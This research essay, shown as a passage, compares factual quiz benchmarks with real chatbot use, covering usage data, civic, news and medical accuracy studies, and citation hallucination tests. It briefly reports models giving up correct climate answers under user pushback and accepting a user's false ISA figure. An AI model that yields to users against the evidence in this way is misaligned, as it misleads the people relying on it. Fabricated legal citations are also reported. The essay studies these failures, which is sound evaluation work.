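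One person asked why saunas don't burn people if water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam. The answer was that water vapour can exist at many temperatures. Another asked what was using the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte disk that showed only 930. Nothing was, because the manufacturer counts in thousands and the computer counts in multiples of 1,024.

In these two cases the asker states the mistake, or nearly does, but many false premises are harder to spot. Someone who asks how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand assumes that the block is strong but never says so. According to the reply, the blocks are weak. In a sample of 50 questions with false premises, 44% depended on an assumed property like this one or on a supposed link between two facts.

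The 26% figure depends on what counts as a false premise. Another team that used the same forum found 10%, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to premises that the replies only partly rejected. The method also relies on popular replies, which can be wrong. The reply about the disk, for example, equates a terabyte with 0.93 tebibytes, when the right figure is about 0.91.

Fewer than 5% of the queries in Natural Questions contain a false premise by Yu and colleagues' definition, probably because that collection was heavily filtered. The type of question may also matter, since asking why something happens assumes that it does, while asking for a date assumes very little. Yu and colleagues found shares similar to the forum's in questions about research papers and on social media, so the forum is not an outlier. A quarter seems a fair estimate of how often questions contain a false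 premise when people want an explanation, but too high when they are looking up a name.

### Answers that depend on when and where

Quiz writers avoid questions whose answers change, but people who ask when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out mean the next one, or perhaps the latest. Min and colleagues had to limit the answers to the three most recent seasons before January 2018, so a system that gave the date that is correct today would get no credit. About 7% of the queries depended on time, if all 100 questions in their sample were ambiguous, as the shares suggest.

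The right answer can also depend on place, which people often forget to mention. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) gives the example of a user who asked about parking near 72nd Street without naming the city.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives an idea of how often the answer depends on the user's circumstances. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which a panel of people in the United States agreed to share. It found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and that 53% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. The right answers to most of these questions presumably vary with the state and the year, and a model that has learned only last year's tax threshold would give the wrong figure if the threshold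 has since changed.

### Questions with no short answer

Only 36% of the queries in Natural Questions had a short answer or a yes-or-no answer, and some of the others needed a paragraph. For this reason, *WildSEEK* (2026), a collection of 3,077 information-seeking requests that people sent to chatbots, separates "factoid" requests from "analytical" ones.

Some questions have short answers that people dispute. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) classes "What is the best team in the league?" as both subjective and incomplete, since it doesn't name the league or say what "best" means. In the Rutgers panel, 43% of political conversations, or about 3% of all conversations, concerned society at large. Many of these must touch on matters where no answer key could satisfy everyone.

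Benchmarks tend to leave such requests out. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations and found that the benchmarks focused on science and fact lookup, while users wanted well-organised explanations and knowledge they could apply. The users had agreed to share their chats and most wrote in English, so they may not be typical. But *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) found a similar gap across public benchmarks in general, most of which test code, mathematics or factual recall.

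### Missing context and follow-up questions

A quiz question contains everything a player needs, but a message to a chatbot may make sense only in light of earlier ones. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give the invented example of a user who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". They use it to explain why they had to look at earlier messages before classifying a new one. Such exchanges are common. WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations that users agreed to share, has more than 2.5 million turns.

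People also leave out details that the chatbot can't find in earlier messages, either to save time or because they aren't sure what they need. A human expert would normally ask for them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask a follow-up question.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested how missing details in a request affect the long reports written by agents that search the web. Each report was scored by the share of the user's needs it covered. Removing or blurring a single key detail lowered the score for a large proportion of requests, and removing more lowered it further. Leaving out the user's preferences usually made less difference. The study found no evidence that the agents made up more of the claims they gave sources for. The reports were apparently as factual as before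 but answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, a failure that a test of factual accuracy would not detect.

### What people ask chatbots

These differences would matter little if people mostly asked chatbots questions like "Who was president after Lincoln?" To find out what people do ask, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A program removed personal details, and a language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No person read the messages. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, checked the model's choices against human judgments on WildChat conversations.

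The categories fall into seven topics. "Seeking Information" covers facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. "Practical Guidance" covers advice tailored to the user, such as a training plan for the race. By July 2025, Practical Guidance made up about 29% of messages, while Seeking Information and Writing each made up about 24%.

OpenAI has continued the series under the name Signals, and the October 2026 release covers a million messages a month. The table gives the shares for September 2026. Most come from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The approximate figure for Seeking Information comes from Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Data*, and the last row is the remaining share.

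| Topic | What it includes | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 28.1% |
| Writing | Editing, drafting, translating, summarising | 21.4% |
| Seeking Information | Specific facts, products, recipes | About 20% |
| Multimedia | Making and analysing images | 8.8% |
| Technical Help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 4.6% |
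| Self-expression and other | Chat, personal reflection, role play, unclear requests | About 17% |

The drop in Seeking Information from 24% to about 20% may not be real. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals samples all messages evenly, whereas the 2025 paper took one message per conversation. Long conversations therefore count for more in Signals, which would lower the share if people look up facts in short conversations. The data also cover only personal accounts and, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, exclude OpenAI's coding agent and people who opted out of having their messages used.

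Usage varies between chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, but they cite an Anthropic study that found 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. Part of the difference is that the Anthropic study included only conversations that might involve a job.

Hutchinson (2026), in *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US*, reports a Pew survey in which most users said they used AI to help with searches. This is consistent with the 20% figure because the survey counts people, while the logs count messages. Someone who uses AI to look up one fact a week and edit emails every day would count as a search user in the survey but add very little to Seeking Information in the logs.

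### How much of this resembles a quiz?

Seeking Information is the topic closest to quiz questions, but it is much broader. The label covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia to legal questions, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title that used donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. We can estimate the topic's share of closed questions in two ways.

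WildChat's creators classed 6.3% of its queries as factual question answering, according to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's topics to the Australian part of WildChat and classed 20% of it as Seeking Information. If the rest of WildChat is similar, fewer than a third of its information-seeking requests are plain factual questions.

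The other estimate starts with the 20% of ChatGPT messages and assumes that 36% of them have a short answer, as Natural Questions queries did. That leaves about 7% of all messages. If half of those have more than one plausible answer, as AmbigQA suggests, only 3% to 4% of messages are as well-formed as a quiz question.

Both estimates could easily be too low, because some closed questions fall under other topics. A student who asks when something happened may be counted under tutoring, and a question about a normal resting heart rate may be counted under health. Both estimates also depend on unreliable comparisons. WildChat's users chose to share their chats, and people may type different things into Google than into a chatbot. Definitions alone can change such figures a lot. In the Rutgers data, health is the main subject of 10% of conversations, but a broader count that includes emotional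 support gives 22%.

A reasonable guess is that about one message in ten is a closed factual question, though half or double that would also fit the evidence. Even at 5%, ChatGPT users would have sent about 130 million such questions a day in June 2025, out of about 2.6 billion daily messages.

### Facts inside practical requests

Defenders of factual benchmarks can reply that people also depend on closed facts they don't ask for, so counting questions underestimates how much those facts matter. A runner who wants a training plan to qualify for the Boston Marathon never asks for the qualifying time, but a plan built around the wrong time would fail. An email to a tax office may need the right deadline, and advice about a headache may need the right dose. *WildClaims* (2025) looks for such facts in ordinary conversations. It took 3,000 English WildChat conversations, excluding mathematics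 and coding, extracted the factual claims from the chatbot's replies, and identified those worth checking, whatever the user had asked for.

This is a strong argument for testing recall, because users seem unlikely to catch an error in a fact they didn't ask about. They seldom challenge even the answers they did ask for. In the Rutgers panel, only 0.22% of political conversations included a request for evidence, and in 0.36% the user cited a source from elsewhere. Some may have checked elsewhere without telling the chatbot, so the true rate of checking is probably higher.

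The argument is weaker for the particular facts in quiz benchmarks. Dates and people's names make up more than half of SimpleQA's answers, while practical requests are more likely to depend on doses, deadlines, prices and rules, many of which change. AA-Omniscience is closer to practical requests because it has questions on law, health and business. But in both benchmarks the question specifies which fact to supply. The runner doesn't mention qualifying times in the request, so the model has to infer that it needs one, and that the time depends on the runner's age and sex, which the runner may not have given.

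## How reliable are the answers when questions come from ordinary use?

An answer to a practical question can give last year's figure, apply another country's rule or cite a page that doesn't support it, and quizzes don't test for these faults. Researchers who look for them usually need people to read the answers, and each team chooses its own questions and decides what counts as a serious fault. Their percentages are therefore hard to compare with quiz scores or with each other.

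### Rules, rights and public services

The fact-checking charity Full Fact is building a benchmark from questions about British public life. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria, only some of which a normal quiz benchmark covers.

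| Criterion | What the fact checkers looked for | Does a closed quiz test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | True claims that fairly represent the evidence | Yes, one fact at a time |
| Transparency | Good sources, and honesty about uncertainty | Only if it records abstentions or confidence |
| Timeliness | Current information, and awareness that it may be out of date | No, because quiz writers avoid answers that change |
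| Consistency | The same answer on different days and in different wordings | Only if someone repeats or rewords the questions |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without spreading misinformation | No |

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Such mistakes matter most when the figure determines what someone can claim or has to pay.

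Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, patients in England pay a charge for prescriptions unless they are exempt, while prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot that gives the English charge as the British one would mislead a patient in Cardiff, even if the amount is correct for England.

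In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Someone who asked only once could not have noticed.

Asking each question about 70 times is a good way to find such changes, but 22 questions are too few to show how often a chatbot fails on civic questions in general. Even if the 22 were a random sample and a chatbot got them all right, it could still fail on almost 13% of similar questions, since a chatbot with that failure rate would get all 22 right about 5% of the time (0.873²²).

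The consumer organisation Which? had earlier tested six AI tools on questions about money, travel and consumer rights. Which?'s *Can you trust AI* ranked Perplexity first. The other scores ran from 55% for Meta AI to 70% for the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to TechRound. In one question, the testers deliberately gave the allowance for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure. Which? also found that Copilot promised a full refund on flights in every case, which the law does not guarantee. Even so, the testers thought the tools could be very useful for basic research.

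An average score can also hide a few very bad answers. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services, such as what capital gains tax is. It found extremely high variance in every model, with a "long tail" of poor answers. Models also became less accurate when the prompt included examples to follow, because they wrote less and relied more on information that the government's website did not support. Examples had the opposite effect on GPT-3 when it answered quiz questions, doubling its score on Natural Questions.

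Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, news outlets published error rates for chatbots' answers to voters that ranged from 5.1% to almost 40%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of eight outlets, points out that the figures come from different studies, questions and months. Even within one study, by an organisation called IFPG, the rate was 5.1% for all questions but 13.9% for questions about the practicalities of voting. The mix of questions alone can change the overall error rate considerably. If a chatbot is wrong on 14% of practical questions and 3% of the rest, its overall error rate is 5.2% when a fifth of the questions are practical and 8.5% when half are.

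### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The share rises to 81% if minor problems are included, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

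The most common type of "issue", found in 31% of answers, was a serious problem with sources, such as crediting a broadcaster with an incorrect claim it had not made. Major accuracy errors, which include invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. So at least 25% of the answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy error. A headline such as *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* makes the assistants sound less accurate than they were, though 20% is still a high rate of major errors for people who want to follow the news.

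Some of the errors were outdated answers, which quiz writers take care to prevent. The German broadcaster DW received one answer that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, and another that named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. DW found accuracy problems in 29% of the answers to its questions, compared with 20% overall.

Gemini raised the average considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers and serious sourcing problems in 72%, while every other assistant had serious sourcing problems in less than 25%. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35% of theirs on average.

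The study repeated and extended an earlier one by the BBC alone. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists marked the same four assistants on 100 news questions in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. The second round added many countries, languages and markers, so the fall to 45% is not a clean measure of improvement. The EBU and BBC saw progress in some areas but concluded that assistants were "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". The assistants have changed a great deal since the second round, so the percentages describe the products of 2025.

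The markers were journalists, who know the news well and can spot a subtle distortion. They also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers and object to how the assistants use their reporting. That doesn't make their verdicts wrong, but it is a reason to put more weight on the accuracy errors, which outsiders can check, than on judgments about which sourcing problems are significant.

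### Follow-up questions and cited sources

A chatbot that cites its sources gives users a way to check its answers, if the sources support what it says. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard*, using conversations about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. They prepared 950 opening questions and had a second language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions. In one opening question, the model has to say whether a court should admit a witness's testimony at the trial of a mechanic accused of assault. The witness would testify that, the night before the assault, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

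The team told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then took up to five claims from each answer, searched for the sources and read their full text where it could. A claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In one example, an answer cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, so the claim counted as a hallucination. In programming, where models rarely cite sources, the whole answer failed if it contained a single invented software package or function.

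The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of answers.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
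| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

These figures measure whether the cited sources support the claims, so a true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong source to it. Without web search, the models had to produce their citations from memory, which is hard. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims about research papers, and the judge agreed with them 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other 93% of the time.

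HalluHard's questions did not come from ordinary users. Fan and colleagues took the legal questions mostly from an earlier study, which included bar exam questions, and had GPT-5-mini write many of the others from paper abstracts and medical guidelines. They looked for obscure material, and half of the research questions are about papers with only 5 to 30 citations. HalluHard resembles ordinary use in its long answers and follow-up questions, but its subjects are harder than most of what people ask about.

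In law, research and medicine, failures became more common with follow-up questions, a pattern that single questions can't reveal. The models' earlier answers remained in the conversation, and later answers sometimes built on their errors. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again later. In programming, failures became less common, probably because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

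The simulated users in HalluHard ask friendly questions, but real users sometimes insist that a correct answer is wrong. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The word "eventually" matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of challenges. Still, the result shows that a model may abandon a correct answer later in a conversation, and a quiz records only the first answer.

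### Does web search solve the problem?

With web search, models can answer nearly all closed questions correctly. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so little room for improvement remains. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools help, but warns that newsroom work is messier than a benchmark.

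Search reduced failures in HalluHard too, but much less completely. It halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut the rate for GPT-5.2 by more than a quarter. Failure rates rose in two of the table's eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. Each legal figure is based on up to 1,500 claims and each programming figure on 600 answers, so the standard errors of these differences are at least 1.7 and 2.6 points, and both rises could easily be due to chance. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that search helps with research and medical questions, and no good evidence that it makes answers worse in any subject.

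Search mostly removed invented references. On research questions, the share of claims whose source could not be found or was wrong fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Sources that existed but didn't support the claim remained common, at 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also suspect that Opus did better because it cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 went to the papers themselves. If so, part of Opus's lead came from choosing sources that are easier to read.

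The remaining errors are harder for a user to catch. A user who looks up an invented paper finds nothing and knows that something is wrong, but when a link leads to a real paper on the right subject, the user has to read it to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

Search works much better on a quiz partly because a closed question asks for one fact, which somebody has usually stated in a sentence on a web page. SimpleQA's question writers had to find such a page before submitting a question. A long answer about a medical guideline needs many facts, some of which may appear only deep inside a document.

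Search also brings in false information from the web. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes how researchers invented a disease called "bixonimania" in 2024 and put fabricated studies about it online to test how easily falsehoods reach AI systems. A model that reported those studies accurately would still give a false answer. HalluHard's judge might well pass such an answer, because it checks claims against the sources without checking whether the sources are correct.

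### When people use a model to assess their symptoms

Most of these tests leave out the person asking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that included them. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

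Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose the level of care and name the conditions they had considered. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

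When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

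The transcripts show where the information was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points on average, happened because people often didn't give the models all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

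The second drop was larger, at 34 points or more. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Including the right condition in a list helps little if the user can't tell which one it is.

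The models also made mistakes. One told a British participant to call a partial American phone number and recommended the Australian emergency line. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models typically reached the pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. IBM had already learned from Watson that naming a disease from a tidy description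 is only part of a doctor's work.

Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real people either. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results for individual scenarios were unrelated to theirs. This is a reason for caution about HalluHard, whose follow-up questions also come from a language model.

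The trial has limits. The participants were not ill, received £2.25 each and had little to lose from a careless answer. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, which the control group could easily find good information about, so a model might be more useful for rare ones. All three models are long out of date.

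### Newer medical tests

A more recent trial had a much better result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students worked with a language model and 34 without one. Those with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model chose the right diagnosis, and none of the others did.

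These users were in the later years of medical school, and nearly all had used language models before. They could give the model the relevant findings and judge its answers, the two steps where the public had failed. The cases also included diseases that few people would think of unaided, so the model could help more. The trial shows that a person and a model can do well together, but it doesn't show that Bean and colleagues' participants would do better with a newer model.

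Even experts can trust a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors who assess skin conditions, without warning them that some of the model's answers were incorrect. Across 736 paired decisions, the model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led some of them to trust wrong answers.

Other recent tests examine the models alone, with mixed results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, which recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that the way the researchers pose the cases may account for some of those failures.

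In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 and two other models answered many patient-style questions about breathing problems accurately and safely. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and was the most consistent, but all three models underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors.

The newer models probably know more medicine than those of 2024, but these tests can't show whether the public benefits, because no member of the public took part. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

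### Errors in real use

Court records document AI mistakes made in ordinary work. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found, by June 2026, 1,598 American court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions.

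The count shows that such errors reach people who should have checked them, but it isn't an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, and the count could have risen because of wider use or closer checking even if the models improved. Courts are also unusually good at catching this kind of mistake because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases, whereas a wrong tax deadline in a private chat leaves no public record.

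AI companies have records of users' conversations and could estimate the true error rate by checking a random sample. This would avoid the main weakness of the other studies, in which researchers choose the questions. But it would be harder than marking a quiz, because the checker has to work out what the user meant and whether the answer was right for that person on that day. Automatic checking also becomes less informative when errors are rare. If 3% of answers contain an error, and an automatic checker catches all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, the measured error rate will be about 8%.

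### Do the best quiz models also do best here?

Larger and newer models from the same company tend to do better on both kinds of test. In HalluHard, without web search, the average failure rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Quiz scores improve in much the same way, so a company's own quiz results are some guide to whether its next model will be more reliable.

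Trivia scores are a much weaker guide to which company's model is best. In the February 2026 experiment on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 22 points above GPT-5's and 34 points above Claude Opus 4.5's. Gemini's lead over Opus disappeared in HalluHard, again without search, where Opus failed on 60.0% of items, Gemini on 61.9% and GPT-5 with reasoning on 64.8%. The two teams may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the loss of a 34-point lead. HalluHard requires models to support their claims as well as recall facts, and recalling more dates and names evidently doesn't help much with supporting claims.

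Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025. A month later, the EBU and BBC news study reported that the Gemini assistant had by far the most significant issues. The assistant may not have been running that model, and most of its faults concerned sources, which a closed-book quiz doesn't test. But people use the assistant, including its search tool and the way it cites sources, so a score for the model alone leaves out much of what they get.

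The models' order also changed in Bean and colleagues' trial. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions when it had the full scenario, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The conversation results have margins of error of about six points either way, so this reversal may be due to chance. Command R+ also searched the internet before answering, but its users were no more successful than users of the other models.

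Comparisons between hallucination rates are even less useful, because the same term covers different measurements. The 4.2% in Voss's title is Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience, which is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. HalluHard's 30.2% for Opus with search is mostly a share of the claims that a judge could check. We therefore can't tell from these two numbers which model is more reliable.

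Models that abstain on quiz questions may not do so in ordinary use either. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen just enough about them to produce a plausible answer. They also abstained far more on these short questions than in the long answers of the main test. So a model that replies "I don't know" when a quiz asks for an obscure fact may still supply one, unprompted, in a long explanation.

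## What are quiz questions still good for?

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people to find out how well the public used chatbots for medical questions, and Full Fact's staff marked ten weeks of answers by hand. Tests with closed questions can't replace such studies, but they cost far less and can separate causes of error that are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, such as a model lacking a fact and a model failing to produce a fact it has.

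### The case for closed questions

Quiz questions are cheap to write, and short answers take little work to mark. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš paid $18.57 to have an OpenAI model write 3,000 short factual questions and 600 longer ones from Wikipedia articles. They checked all 3,600 by hand and found errors in only 77. Long answers take far more work to mark. SAFE, a program that checks the facts in a response against Google results, takes 28 minutes per response, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). At that rate, checking 1,000 responses one at a time would take 19 days.

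Quiz questions are cheap to run, so a test can include many of them. If a model gets half of the questions right, the standard error of its score is about 11 percentage points with 22 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. Scores also hardly change between runs. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found so little variation that they considered one run per model enough. *HalluLens* (2025) also reports low variation on SimpleQA. Individual answers can still change between runs, but the changes largely cancel out in the average.

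A quiz taken without documents or search tests little besides what a model can recall, and its score helps researchers interpret other tests. For example, BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six models these questions without search tools, and one of them, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts. This closed-book test showed that a high BrowseComp score can partly reflect what a model already knew.

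### Does knowing more help a model search?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs stored knowledge even when it has search tools. If it has learned what "MCP" means, it can write a better query, and it doesn't have to spend time looking up facts it has already learned.

People use what they already know to search for what they don't. In *Cheater's Bowl* (He, Mao and Boyd-Graber, 2022), 31 trivia players searched Wikipedia for answers to hard questions. About 16% of their queries contained words that appeared in neither the question nor the pages they had read. One player, given a clue about something first observed in a superacid, searched for the chemist George Olah, whose page contains the answer (carbocations). The researchers then gave a question-answering system the players' searches as a starting point, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 38% on questions that had taken players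 at least three queries. Most of the gain came from the players' better choice of keywords from the question itself, and only a small part came from outside knowledge. But choosing the most specific term also takes some knowledge of the subject.

Language models also rely on what they already know when they search. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, more than half of the models' queries built on information that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in the search results. This works well if the model already has roughly the right answer in mind. *LiveBrowseComp* tests what happens when it doesn't, using 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Every model got less than 2% right without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People did about equally well on both sets, solving 31% of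 the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp.

MiniMax M2.5, which had recalled the most BrowseComp answers without search, came last on the new questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had recalled the fewest, did better than any other open-weight model. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but these results count against the idea that a model with more stored facts is generally better at finding new ones.

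The researchers also report that BrowseComp scores predicted models' ranking on the new questions (a rank correlation of 0.74) less well than their ranking on a Chinese version of BrowseComp (0.87). Much of the difference comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. For the other ten models, the rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new questions, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.92, so models that searched well for old facts mostly searched well for new ones.

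In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that small models, which know little, searched less often than large ones despite needing to search more, and often made up answers instead. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to look up everything it needed. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, on four sets of multi-step questions.

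| Question set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B, trained to always search | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Frames | 15.2 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the small model scored nearly as high as one almost 20 times its size, so routinely searching made up for most of the knowledge it lacked. It scored well below the larger model on the two harder sets, but the larger model probably also reasons better, so the gap can't be due to knowledge alone.

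Stored knowledge does save searches. When Liu and colleagues had the large model answer from memory the 10% of queries where its confidence was highest, its HotpotQA score fell by only 0.6 points, while the small model's fell by 15. The drawback for the user is that an agent can't cite a source for what it recalls from memory. *RAVine* (2025) found that more than half of the key facts some search agents reported could have come from memory.

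### Do short answers predict long ones?

ul Islam and colleagues tested whether a model that gets a fact right in a short answer also gets it right in a long one. Each of their 600 longer requests combined five of the short questions about one topic, so a model had to supply the same five facts one at a time and then in a single reply. They compared 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

Nearly all the models were more accurate on the short questions. Almost every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both on 73% to 78% of the facts. Every model was wrong in both more often than right in both.

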